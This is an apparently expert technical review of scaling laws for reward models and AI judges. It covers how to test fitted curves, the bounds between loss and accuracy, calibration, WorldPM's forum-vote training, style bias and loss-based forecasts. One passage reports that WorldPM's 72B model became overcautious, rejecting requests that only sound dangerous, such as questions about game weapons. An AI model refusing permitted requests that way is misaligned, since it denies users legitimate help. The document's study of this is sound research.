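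The choice of measure also mattered. The average game score extrapolated much worse than Elo in both games, and in Craftax it didn't follow the fitted law even within the measured range. The overall trend also hid a reversal in Craftax, where a larger model was ahead of a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, behind it at 3 × 10¹⁴, and ahead again by 10¹⁵. The team attributes this to agents learning to enter a dungeon at this stage and giving up the fighting skills that had earned them points before. Replacing one skill with another needed little extra capacity, and the smaller model could be trained on more gameplay for the same compute. The reversal would not have shown up if the measurements had been spaced a little further apart.

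### How to test a fit, in order

The first step is to tune the hyperparameters at each model size. Lourie and colleagues calculate that, if random noise between runs is small, the remaining error after M random settings shrinks in proportion to $M^{-2/\gamma}$, where γ is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. Getting equally close to the best loss takes about 14 settings if one hyperparameter matters, 100 if two do, and 858 if three do. In their worked example, the best plan is to try the most settings at the smallest size but use the most compute at the largest, where errors have the greatest effect on the forecast. They have not yet tried this plan. A simpler check is to double the number of settings tried at the smallest size; if the best loss still falls noticeably, the losses aren't ready to fit.

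Lourie and colleagues expect a few widely spaced model sizes to be far more informative than many close together. In the POLAR example, if the two curves met at 5 million and 5 billion parameters instead of 50 million and 1 billion, the gap between them at the midpoint would be about 0.0135 instead of 0.0025, large enough to see above the scatter. Testing a curve with a floor also takes at least four sizes, because its three constants usually let it pass exactly through three falling losses.

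A test of a fitted curve should hold out all the losses for the largest model size. *M3* (2026), a paper on models of financial-market data, had four losses at each of five sizes. It removed all four for one size, refitted the law to the other 16, predicted the missing losses, and repeated this for every size. The average error was 0.66%, and it was 0.53% for the largest size, 1.27 billion parameters. Only the result for the largest size tests a forecast for bigger models, since predicting a size in the middle is interpolation. The largest size was only about 3.5 times the next one down, so the result gives little evidence about a forecast for a model 100 times larger.

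The next step is to compare different formulas on the held-out models, because the best formula for one set of models may not be the best for another. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) fitted six formulas to each of nine sets of training runs and tested them on the runs with the most compute. On one well-known set of language models, the typical error ranged from about 0.8% to about 7% depending on the formula. The paper's own formula had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests, but on a set of small language models trained on simple stories, its error was more than twice that of the best alternative.

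Bryant and Liu's formula also allows for overfitting. Loss always falls as model size grows in the usual power law, but in their formula it can rise again once the model is too large for its dataset. This could matter for reward models, which often have few human labels to learn from.

The last step is to give an interval for the prediction. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) uses a standard method, which combines the forecast's sensitivity to small changes in each fitted constant with the uncertainty in those constants to get a standard error σ. The interval is the forecast plus or minus t times σ, where t depends on how many more data points there are than constants. For a 95% interval, t is about 2 with plenty of data, but 4.3 with five models and a curve with three constants.

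An interval for the fitted curve is too narrow as a forecast for a single new model, because a new model's loss will also scatter around the curve. Repeating runs with different random seeds, as Zhao and Ren suggest, measures that scatter. The M3 researchers had only one run for each combination of size and data, and they state that their intervals leave out variation between runs and assume the formula is right.

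The assumed shape of the curve can matter more than all the uncertainty the interval includes. The five illustrative POLAR sizes show this, with the scatter that an R² of 0.9886 implies. A pure power law fitted to them gives a 95% interval for a new model, scatter included, of 0.331 to 0.356 at 7 billion parameters. This contains the 0.352 predicted by the curve with a floor of 0.30. At 70 billion parameters, the interval is 0.295 to 0.328, which excludes the 0.335 predicted by the curve with the floor. A developer who reported only that interval would rule out a curve that fits the five small models about equally well.

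## Converting a loss into an accuracy

Suppose the pure power law fitted to POLAR's losses holds, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters does reach a loss of 0.343, down from 0.373 at 1 billion. How many more pairs would it rank correctly? The two losses can't answer that. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, a loss of 0.373 is consistent with any accuracy from 73.1% to 87.7%, and the fall to 0.343 raises the ends of that range by only 2.2 and 1.5 points. (POLAR's loss comes from telling policies apart, so these would be accuracies on that task, not on human preferences.)

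### How loss can change without accuracy

Training a reward model amounts to logistic regression on score differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out. The loss depends on the size of each difference, while accuracy depends only on its sign.

A reward model that scores the two responses in every pair 1.96 apart and ranks 87.7% of the pairs correctly has a loss of 0.373. Doubling all its scores doesn't change the rankings, so the accuracy stays the same. But the loss rises to 0.50, because the loss on each misranked pair increases from 2.10 to 3.95.

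Some uses of a reward model depend only on how it ranks responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, so any score that rises with the true reward is sufficient. They propose training with an ordinary classifier instead of the Bradley-Terry loss, and their experiments support it as an alternative across more than 12,000 runs. The argument holds exactly for best-of-N sampling, which uses only the top-scoring response, but is weaker for reinforcement learning, where the size of the gaps between scores also affects the updates.

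A developer can correct a bad choice of scale after training. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) divides a loss into calibration error, which the best possible adjustment of the model's probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. In the example, halving the doubled scores removes 0.13 of calibration error and leaves 0.373 of refinement error. Two reward models with losses of 0.37 and 0.50 may therefore differ only in scale, so it helps to recalibrate both on held-out pairs before comparing them.

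Even after recalibration, the loss doesn't determine the accuracy. Suppose a calibrated model gives a probability of 70% to its preferred response in every pair. Its accuracy is 70% and its loss is 0.611. A second calibrated model gives 50% to each response in half of these pairs and 90% to its preferred response in the other half. Its accuracy is the average of 50% and 90%, which is also 70%, but its loss is 0.509. The second model better separates hard pairs from easy ones, which a scaling curve would show as a large improvement, but it ranks no more pairs correctly.

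### The range of accuracies at a given loss

Some limits do hold. If a model ranks a pair wrongly, it has given the labelled response a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that pair is at least ln 2. The loss on any other pair is at least zero. The average loss L is therefore at least ln 2 times the share of pairs the model gets wrong, which means that for any model

$$\text{accuracy} \ge 1 - \frac{L}{\ln 2}$$

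Calibration narrows the range. Consider all the pairs where the model gives probability e to the response it scores lower, so that e is between 0 and 1/2. A calibrated model is wrong on exactly a share e of these pairs, and its average loss on them is the binary entropy, here in natural units (nats):

$$h(e) = -e \ln e - (1-e)\ln(1-e)$$

Over the whole test set, the error rate is the average of e and the loss is the average of h(e). So the problem is to find how large or small the average of e can be when the average of h(e) is fixed.

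The function h rises from 0 at e = 0 to ln 2 at e = 1/2, and it is concave, meaning that it curves over as it rises. A straight line between its two ends, 2e ln 2, lies below the curve everywhere in between. The loss is therefore at least 2 ln 2 times the error rate, which limits how large the error rate can be. For the other limit, the average of a concave function is never more than the function of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the loss is at most h(error rate). The error rate must then be at least h⁻¹(L), where the inverse is the value between 0 and 1/2. Together,

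$$1 - \frac{L}{2\ln 2} \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; 1 - h^{-1}(L)$$

These are old results in information theory. Hu and Xing (2012), in *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications*, credit the lower bound on error to Robert Fano, who proposed his inequality in 1952, and the upper bound to a 1965 result by Kovalevskij. Their formulas use entropy in bits, so a Bradley-Terry loss has to be divided by ln 2 first. Entering 0.373 directly gives a minimum accuracy of 81%, when the true minimum for a calibrated model is 73%.

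The table applies both sets of limits to the losses that POLAR's size formula predicts.

| Parameters | Predicted loss | Minimum accuracy, any model | Minimum accuracy, calibrated | Maximum accuracy, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.424 | 38.8% | 69.4% | 84.9% |
| 1 billion | 0.373 | 46.2% | 73.1% | 87.7% |
| 7 billion | 0.343 | 50.5% | 75.3% | 89.2% |

Without calibration, a loss of 0.373 doesn't guarantee that the model is more accurate than a coin toss, nor does it rule out perfect accuracy. A badly underconfident model that gives the right response a probability of 69% on every pair has a loss of 0.373 and an accuracy of 100%.

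Calibrated models with a loss of 0.373 can have accuracies from 73.1% to 87.7%. The most accurate gives its choice a probability of 87.7% on every pair and is right 87.7% of the time. The least accurate gives its choice a probability of 100% on 46.2% of the pairs, and is right on all of them, but gives both options 50% on the remaining 53.8%. It gets half of those right, for a total of 73.1%. If it got all of them wrong, its accuracy would be 46.2%, which is the minimum for any model with this loss, calibrated or not.

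Real reward models fall between these two limits. For instance, a calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly from 50% to 100% has a loss of exactly 0.5 and an accuracy of 75%, which is closer to the upper limit at that loss (80.0%) than to the lower one (63.9%). Noisy labels can also bring a model closer to the upper limit. In the earlier example, where people split 73 to 27 on every pair, the best possible reward model has the same confidence on every pair, so its accuracy is the highest that its loss permits.

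At a loss of 0.373, the range of possible accuracies is 14.6 points wide, but the fall to 0.343 raises its lower end by only 2.2 points and its upper end by 1.5. The curve is therefore consistent with 85% accuracy for a 1-billion-parameter model and 80% for a 7-billion-parameter model. That outcome is unlikely, since models of one family trained on the same data probably spread their confidence in similar ways. If they do, a gain of roughly two points is a sensible guess, but the loss curve doesn't record accuracy, and the guess also depends on which curve is right. With the floor of 0.30 from the earlier comparison, the predicted loss at 7 billion parameters is 0.352 and the gain shrinks to between 1.0 and 1.5 points.

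This arithmetic is unnecessary if developers report accuracy as well as loss. They can calculate both from the same scores on the same held-out pairs.

### Checking calibration

The narrower limits apply only to calibrated models. Bai and colleagues' helpfulness reward models were very well calibrated, but other reward models vary. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured the calibration of public reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where the model scores four responses to each prompt and should score the best one highest. They converted the four scores into a probability that each response is the best, then calculated the expected calibration error. To do this, they sorted the predictions into bins by probability, found the difference in each bin between the average probability and how often the predictions came true, and averaged those differences,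 giving more weight to fuller bins.

Better-calibrated reward models also tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for instructions with exact constraints. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance allow degrees of correctness, which a model's confidence can follow, while a small error can make a mathematical answer completely wrong. So a high place on an accuracy leaderboard is some evidence of calibration, but a developer who wants to use the narrower limits should measure calibration itself, preferably on the kind of task the reward model will score.

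### Detecting a gain of one or two points

Even if the 7-billion-parameter reward model really is 1.5 points more accurate, a benchmark may not show it. If a model ranks a share p of n independent pairs correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 0.7 points for 3,162 pairs and an accuracy of 80%. If each of two models has its own test set of this size, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is 1.0 point, so a true gain of 1.5 points will usually not be statistically significant.

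Testing both models on the same pairs helps a lot, because the pairs that both get right or both get wrong drop out of the comparison. Let b be the share of pairs that only the larger model ranks correctly and c the share that only the smaller one does. The gain is b − c, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

If the models differ in this way on 8% of the pairs, the standard error for a 1.5-point gain is 0.5 points, so the gain is three standard errors from zero. If they differ on 20%, the standard error is 0.8 points and the gain is again hard to tell from noise. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-point gain at the usual 5% significance level needs about 11,000 pairs per model with separate test sets, but only about 2,800 shared pairs if the models differ on 8% of them. Papers that report only the two accuracies leave out b and c, so readers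 can't do this calculation.

Treating every pair as independent can also make a benchmark look more precise than it is. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested judges on a sample of 1,350 pairs from RM-Bench, which makes nine pairs from each prompt by varying the style of the two answers. The sample therefore covers only about 150 prompts. One judge scored 76.7%, with a 95% interval of 71% to 81%, which Subramanian calculated by resampling prompts. If the 1,350 pairs had been independent, the interval would have been less than half as wide.

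### Fitting accuracy directly

A developer who cares about accuracy can fit a curve to accuracy and skip the conversion. Bai and colleagues did this in 2022 with reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. On helpfulness data, they found that accuracy roughly followed

$$0.72 + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000} + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{100\text{ billion}}$$

where D is the number of comparisons in the training data and P is the number of parameters. They don't give the base of the logarithm. Elsewhere in the paper they put log(64) at about 4.2, which is the natural logarithm, so the formula presumably uses it as well. In that case, a tenfold increase in parameters adds 1.6 points and a tenfold increase in data adds 3.5. If the logarithm were to base 10, the gains would be only 0.7 and 1.5 points.

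The team wanted to know whether to spend money on a larger reward model or on more human labels. By this formula, doubling the data adds about one percentage point of accuracy, and getting the same gain from size alone takes about 4.4 times the parameters. Going from 72% to 80% would take about 200 times the data or about 90,000 times the parameters, if the trend continued that far.

The fit for data is less reliable than it looks. Bai and colleagues trained each reward model once through the dataset, at a fixed learning rate, and recorded its accuracy along the way, rather than training a separate model for each amount of data. Points from one run aren't independent, and a model partway through such a run may be less accurate than one trained on the same amount of data with the learning rate lowered towards the end. Bai and colleagues describe the fit as rough and give no error bars.

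More importantly, it didn't carry over to other data. Accuracy was less predictable when the team trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. On a dataset of comparisons between summaries, the same seven sizes didn't follow a simple law, and accuracy changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. Bai and colleagues suggest that this may be because a model with 6 billion parameters wrote the summaries. Perhaps a reward model much smaller than the model that wrote the summaries misses differences that people notice, though they didn't test this. A line fitted to the models on one side of the change would have predicted the accuracy of those on the other side poorly.

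### A family of judges in 2026

Subramanian's tests include a more recent comparison of sizes, using Jared Palmer's Kev models. These small open models answer a multiple-choice question about a text by giving each option a probability, without writing anything first, so they work as answer-only judges. Their training data consists of classification datasets, generated policy records, consumer complaints and material about software tools. It contains no human preferences, so their accuracy as judges comes entirely from transfer.

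Subramanian used the models in two ways. In a direct comparison, the model picks the best of the competing responses, which are shown together. With a checklist, it answers yes-or-no questions about each response separately, and the response with the stronger answers wins. JudgeBench tests whether the model can pick the correct answer of two, LLMBar tests whether it can pick the one that follows the instruction better, and RewardBench 2 has four responses per prompt, so guessing scores 25%.

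| Measure | Kev-0.8B | Kev-4B | Kev-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, direct | 54.0% | 66.6% | 69.1% |
| JudgeBench, checklist | 60.6% | 68.3% | 68.9% |
| LLMBar, direct | 48.4% | 71.8% | 74.7% |
| LLMBar, checklist | 60.1% | 81.1% | 81.4% |
| RewardBench 2, direct | 32.7% | 57.3% | 58.0% |
| RewardBench 2, checklist | 32.3% | 71.0% | 73.0% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.144 | 0.058 | 0.098 |
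| Brier score | 0.280 | 0.184 | 0.201 |

The 9B model was more accurate than the 4B model on all six measures, by 0.3 to 2.9 points. Each of its accuracies is within the 4B model's 95% interval. Subramanian used paired tests for the paper's main comparisons but doesn't report one for this comparison. The consistent gains suggest that the larger model is slightly better, though the six measures are not independent because each benchmark appears twice.

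A straight line through the two smaller models, with accuracy plotted against the logarithm of size, overpredicts the gain from 4 to 9 billion parameters. On RewardBench 2 with the checklist, it predicts a gain of about 19 points, but the actual gain was 2. On all six measures, the actual gain was less than half the prediction. The smallest model was close to guessing on several tests, so most of the improvement was a one-time gain from becoming able to do the task at all.

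Prompting method mattered more than model size on two of the three benchmarks. The 4B model with a checklist scored 81.1% on LLMBar, compared with 74.7% for the 9B model using direct comparison, and led by 13 points on RewardBench 2. A curve for judge accuracy therefore describes one size range and one prompting method, and changing the prompt can raise accuracy more than doubling the parameters does.

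Calibration seems to get worse between 4B and 9B. The expected calibration error rises from 0.058 to 0.098, and the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, rises from 0.184 to 0.201. Lower is better for both, and always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. The Brier score penalises confident mistakes, as the Bradley-Terry loss does, so the larger judge seems to have a higher accuracy but a worse loss.

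However, the two models were tested on different sets of pairs. The 4B model's calibration figures come from 4,864 judgments and the 9B model's from 1,538. JudgeBench and LLMBar together provide exactly 1,538 judgments when the judge sees each pair in both orders. The 4,864 figure matches those two plus RM-Bench and the MT-Bench human judgments. In direct comparison, the 4B model is more accurate on both of these additional sets than on JudgeBench or LLMBar. So the 9B model had a harder set of pairs, which could explain some or all of the difference.

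The 9B model can be compared more fairly with other models tested on the smaller set. The 0.8B model was also tested on 1,538 judgments, and the 9B model beats it on both calibration measures. Claude Opus 5.5, which reasons before answering, was tested on 1,536 judgments. Its expected calibration error is 0.087, close to the 9B model's 0.098, but its accuracy on JudgeBench is 94.7%, about 25 points higher. Testing whether calibration worsened between 4B and 9B would require recalculating the 4B model's figures on JudgeBench and LLMBar alone.

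## Checking which preferences the loss was measured on

A reward model's loss depends on which labelled pairs its developers test it on, so the same training run can appear to succeed on one test set and fail on another. The clearest example is WorldPM, a set of reward models that Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University trained in 2025 on forum votes. As the 7-billion-parameter model trained on more votes, its loss fell on tests of spotting flawed answers, rose on some tests of code and science, and soon stopped falling on tests of human opinion.

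### Twelve test sets for each run

To choose a forum, Wang and colleagues trained the same 7B model separately on 800,000 pairs of answers each from StackExchange, Quora and Reddit, then tested the three models on existing benchmarks. On RMB, where GPT-4 supplied most of the labels, the StackExchange model scored 76.7%, the Quora model 66.1% and the Reddit model 59.5%. They chose StackExchange, which also came first on RewardBench, though Reddit beat Quora there by 8 points. Training on StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave similar results on most of the benchmarks, including general chat, so the topic seems to matter less than the community that votes.

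The main experiment used about 15 million StackExchange pairs, labeled by votes much as in Askell and colleagues (2021). The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for a single pass over the pairs. During training, they measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets of three kinds.

| Kind of test | What the label records | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | Which answer has a factual error, strays off topic or is incomplete | Loss falls as a power law | Loss falls as a power law | Loss falls as a power law |
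| Objective (6 sets) | Which answer is correct, in code, mathematics, knowledge or following instructions | No improvement on any set | Falls weakly on two sets, rises on some harder ones | Falls on all six |
| Subjective (3 sets) | Which answer a person or GPT-4 liked better | Levels off or rises | Levels off or rises | Levels off or rises |

The objective results show that forecasts can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Fitting a curve to the 1.5B and 7B results on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, would have suggested that forum votes were useless for it, but the 72B result showed otherwise.

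These power laws relate loss to the amount of training data, not to model size, and the paper gives no exponents or R² values for them. The points on each line also come from a single run at a constant learning rate, so these fits have the same weakness as Bai and colleagues' fit of loss to the amount of data.

The 12 sets don't include safety, which the team covers in an appendix. On RMB's harmlessness test, the loss fell for the 1.5B model, levelled off for the 7B model and rose for the 72B model. The team's explanation, which may be right, is that the 72B model became too cautious about requests that only sound dangerous, such as a question about weapons in a game, but still recognised truly harmful ones well.

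### A sudden drop at 12.6 million pairs

The 72B model's training loss fell smoothly for about the first 12.6 million pairs, then dropped suddenly. At the same time, the gradient, which sets the direction and size of each update, spiked and quickly subsided. Wang and colleagues call this "a moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had learned a more general way to represent preferences.

Repetition can't explain the drop, because every pair was new to the model. But the team shows the drop in only one run, and a change in the mix of pairs at that point could perhaps produce a similar one. Training again with the pairs in a different order would help settle this.

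Whatever the cause, a smooth curve fitted to the first 12 million pairs would have predicted too high a loss for the rest of the run. Refitting the curve afterwards doesn't help much, because going from 12.6 to 15 million pairs is only a quarter of a doubling. That range is too short to show whether the loss returned to its old slope from a lower starting point or began to fall at a new rate, and a forecast for 100 million pairs would depend heavily on which happened.

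### How one change can move two losses in opposite directions

Wang and colleagues think the subjective results have to do with style. Longer answers tend to get more votes on StackExchange, and the models learned this first. Early in training, accuracy was 82% on validation pairs where the higher-voted answer was longer, but only 57% where it was shorter. Accuracy then stayed roughly constant on the former pairs and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data on the latter. With larger models and longer training, the models' choices were also less closely linked to length and markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold text).

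Making a model less sensitive to style lowers its loss only if the annotators weren't swayed by style either. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya et al., 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a popular training set for reward models. When only one of the two answers used list-style formatting, annotators chose that answer 65.5% of the time.

Suppose two answers are equally good and only one has a list. If raters pick the list 65.5% of the time, a reward model that gives it exactly that probability has a loss of 0.644 on such pairs. If more training removes the model's preference for lists, it gives each answer 50% and its loss rises to 0.693. The same change lowers the loss from 0.843 to 0.693 on an adversarial test where the answer with the list is the flawed one in 65.5% of pairs. The average over the two tests falls from 0.744 to 0.693, so a developer who published only the average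 would report an improvement and miss that the model had moved away from what the raters wanted.

Whether it *should* move away from them is a separate question. A list can make an answer easier to use, and an answer may be longer because it is more complete. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public votes on chatbot answers, notes that style bias is hard to separate from genuine preference.

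### Testing the style explanation

To check their explanation, Wang and colleagues borrowed a method from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two language models and vote for one. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reported that controlling for length and markdown changed the site's ranking of models. In the WorldPM version, the predicted preference depends on

$$R = \alpha D + \beta \cdot Z$$

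where D is the difference between the reward model's two scores and Z lists the differences in length and in the numbers of lists, headings and bold elements. The team fits α and β to the labels of the test set. The β term accounts for the raters' taste in style, so a reward model no longer loses out by not sharing it. For the comparison without style control, the team sets β to zero but still fits α. This rescales the scores, so plain overconfidence can't explain whatever trend is left.

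Style control made a large difference on the Chatbot Arena votes and on the GPT-4 labels, and the difference grew with training and model size, as the explanation predicts. With style control, the 72B model moved ahead of the 7B model, except on the GPT-4 labels, where it remained slightly behind.

Controlling for style did not make the loss fall with more data, and the team calls this an open question. Style is an especially weak explanation for the results on HelpSteer2, where trained annotators followed written guidelines. Controlling for it hardly changed the loss there, yet that loss didn't improve with training either. Length and markdown therefore explain much of why the bigger model looked no better, but they don't explain why more votes didn't help.

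Noisy labels are another possible reason, because people disagree about which answer is better and the loss may have been close to its floor. For the Chatbot Arena votes, the team's results are evidence against this. A 7B model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs agreed with those votes 62.8% of the time, while one trained on a similar number of pairs from RLHFlow, a public collection of preference data, reached 65.5%. The votes therefore contained predictable preferences that the first model hadn't learned from the StackExchange pairs.

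*Beyond Correctness* (2025) found something similar in creative writing. Its test pairs leave out answers with obvious errors and pairs with large differences in length, so the labels mostly record taste. On the Chinese pairs, four ordinary reward models averaged 53% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Making the reward model larger did not help, as one with 27 billion parameters scored 51.2% and an 8B model from the same developer scored 52.0%. A 7B judge that wrote out its reasoning first scored 73.3%, so the labels were clearly predictable.

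The most likely explanation is that StackExchange voters and the people who rate chatbots want partly different things. Qwen's *WorldPM-72B* model card suggests that a subjective score averages many qualities, some of which improve with scale while others get worse. HelpSteer2 offers some support, because its annotators rated complexity and verbosity separately, and the loss on both rose during training.

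WorldPM's style features also leave out emoji and emotional tone, which Chen, Chiang and colleagues later added to Chatbot Arena's controls (*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*).

### Style bias in other reward models and judges

WorldPM became less dependent on style as it grew, but this isn't true of reward models in general. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to make them longer, more structured, vaguer, more flattering or heavier in jargon, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. They compared reward models' choices with people's. On average, these features correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and at −0.12 with people's.

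In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a test from Chatbot Arena votes in which style conflicts with the voter's choice. Five reward models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters averaged 32.8% accuracy, well below chance. Because the test selects hard cases, the score is a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary votes, but it shows how heavily these models rely on style. The bias also carried over into training. When the team trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with one of these reward models, its average answer grew from 274 to 331 words, while answer quality, as graded by another language model, rose only from 4.24 to 4.29 out of 10. With a version of the reward model edited to reduce the bias, answers averaged 285 words and scored 4.53.

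Judges' own style preferences affect the labels they provide. According to *PRIMEAPE* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers 11.3 percentage points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them 1.9 points less. When people called a pair a tie and a judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Test sets labelled by different judges can therefore reward different styles.

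### When to stop depends on who is judging

Wang and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to see how this affects the answers a user would get. They generated 256 answers to each prompt with a 7B chat model and used versions of WorldPM from various points in its training to pick the best one. They then scored the picks on two benchmarks that use a language model as the grader.

On Alpaca Eval, the 72B reward model did best after 0.6 million training pairs, or 4% of the data. On Arena Hard, its picks kept improving until about 10 million pairs, or about two-thirds of the data. A developer who watched only Alpaca Eval would have stopped training long before the Arena Hard results peaked.

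The instructions to the graders suggest why. Arena Hard's grader is told to value concise answers and to write its own answer before judging. Alpaca Eval's grader is asked only for the best output from a human perspective, and without style control the benchmark's scores closely followed answer length. WorldPM picked shorter answers as training went on, which suited Arena Hard but not Alpaca Eval. With style control, the 72B model was clearly better than the 7B model on both benchmarks.

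### What survives fine-tuning

Most developers would fine-tune WorldPM on their own preference data. Wang and colleagues did this with three public datasets and compared the results with fine-tuning the same language models without WorldPM. They report results on 18 reward-model tests, with style control. For the 72B model, starting with WorldPM changed average accuracy by the following amounts, in percentage points.

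| Fine-tuning data | Subjective | Objective | Adversarial | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | +1.2 | +5.2 | +3.4 | +0.9 |
| UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | +0.8 | +3.3 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) | +0.6 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

WorldPM helped a lot when human data was scarce. With the smaller HelpSteer2 dataset, accuracy rose on 17 of the 18 tests. With the larger RLHFlow dataset, it rose on 11 and fell on 7, including a 1.6-point drop on one of the mathematics tests.

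The adversarial results are surprising because these tests had the most consistent power law during pretraining, yet the benefit of starting from WorldPM disappeared for the 72B model once there was plenty of fine-tuning data. The team points out that the model already scored around 90% on two of the three adversarial sets before fine-tuning, and suggests that the new data disrupted what it had learned. The 7B model kept an advantage of 1.3 to 4.8 points. The published accuracies on one adversarial set are all multiples of 1/258, which suggests that the set has about 258 pairs. Each accuracy would then have a standard error of more than 2 points, so some of the changes are too small to interpret.

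The best-of-64 results had exceptions too. With RLHFlow, starting from WorldPM lowered the 7B model's Alpaca Eval score from 53.2 to 51.0. It raised the 72B model's score slightly but lowered its length-corrected score by 1.4 points.

The team also fine-tuned the 72B model from checkpoints saved after 5, 10 and 15 million pairs. This comes closer to testing whether a lower pretraining loss is useful than anything Dou and colleagues report for POLAR. Much of the benefit had appeared by 5 million pairs. After that, accuracy on objective tests improved most steadily. The subjective measures fluctuated, though later checkpoints tended to do better.

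Finally, the team trained a 32-billion-parameter policy with each of two 72B reward models, one started from WorldPM and one not. On internal benchmarks graded by a language model, the policy trained with the WorldPM version scored 7.9 points higher on code, 5.0 on following instructions, 4.6 on creative writing, 2.3 on mathematics and 1.1 on open questions. The gain in creative writing is a reason to be cautious about the flat losses on subjective preferences, because a reward model can learn something useful from forum votes that shows up only after fine-tuning on more relevant labels. But the experiment only compares reward models with and without WorldPM, so it can't show whether a larger or longer-trained version would add more.

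### Asking for separate curves and the source of the labels

A developer who presents a falling preference loss as evidence of better alignment should show a separate curve for each kind of test. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) give a simple example of what an average can hide. They trained reward models to recognise the true continuation of a mathematical web page, using batches of 8, 16 or 32 examples.

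| Batch size | Average gain on RewardBench 2 | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0 | +9.6 | +3.4 |
| 16 | +6.7 | +10.7 | +8.3 |
| 32 | +7.7 | +16.1 | +5.4 |

The average rises at every step, but the safety gain was smaller with 32 examples than with 16. That difference isn't visible in the average, though it may partly be luck because these are the best scores reached during training.

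Which curve matters most depends on what the reward model is for. Wang and colleagues point out that developers can now check much mathematics and code with fixed rules, and that they need reward models most for subjective tasks, where no such rules exist. WorldPM's loss did not fall on those tasks. For them, the team recommends improving the annotation and the way reward models represent preferences, rather than adding pretraining data.

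It also matters whose preferences the labels record, which can vary even within one website. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) treats votes, accepted answers and bounties on the mathematics StackExchange as three separate prediction tasks. Readers cast the votes, but the person who asked the question chooses the accepted answer. WorldPM counts acceptance as one extra vote, so an accepted answer with three votes ranks below another answer with five, even though the questioner preferred the first.

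Votes from the same forum can also train reward models to have opposite preferences. Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model to sort pairs of StackExchange answers by how strongly it agreed with the voters, then trained new 7B models on different groups. The model trained on the pairs with the strongest agreement scored 85.4% on RewardBench. The one trained on the pairs with the strongest disagreement scored 15.8%, so it usually preferred the answer that the benchmark labels as worse. The team argues against discarding such pairs, because they may record real preferences that the existing reward model doesn't capture. A low loss on forum votes therefore partly reflects success at predicting preferences that a developer might not want in an assistant.

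The gap between the raters and the people affected can be more serious in other settings. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Yang, 2025) compared the opinions on controversial topics that reward models scored highly with the opinions of different demographic groups, and found a poor match for several groups. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the answers raters preferred were longer and tended to score worse on the criteria most important for patient safety. A reward model that predicted those raters' preferences perfectly would have an excellent loss but would still steer a medical assistant towards less safe answers.

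## Using the record of loss-based forecasts for language models

Researchers have rarely followed a forecast from a reward model's loss through to a trained policy, so nobody knows how often such forecasts come true. Ordinary language models provide a base rate. Their loss measures how badly they predict the next token of held-out text, and researchers have spent years trying to forecast scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning from it. Average scores over many tests have been fairly predictable, but scores on single tests have been much less so.

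### A curve from loss to task error

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They found that the models' average error rate on a set of tasks followed

$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

where L is the loss on held-out text and the other three letters are constants to fit. At high losses, the curve is nearly flat and the error rate is close to ε. The curve gets steeper as the loss falls, so later reductions in loss remove more errors than earlier ones of the same size. To forecast a larger model, the team predicted its loss with a scaling law and put the result into this formula.

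They tested the method on models with 6.9 billion parameters, using six smaller models that together took about a twentieth of the compute. The table gives the gap between predicted and actual error rates, as a percentage of the actual rate.

| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
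| RefinedWeb | 2.94% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The average was far easier to predict than the individual benchmarks because misses in opposite directions cancel. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible ending to a passage, two of the three forecasts were off by about 80%, which would be 24 percentage points if the actual error rate were 30%. Luck probably also contributed to the 0.05% miss, since the same method missed by 2.94% with different training text.

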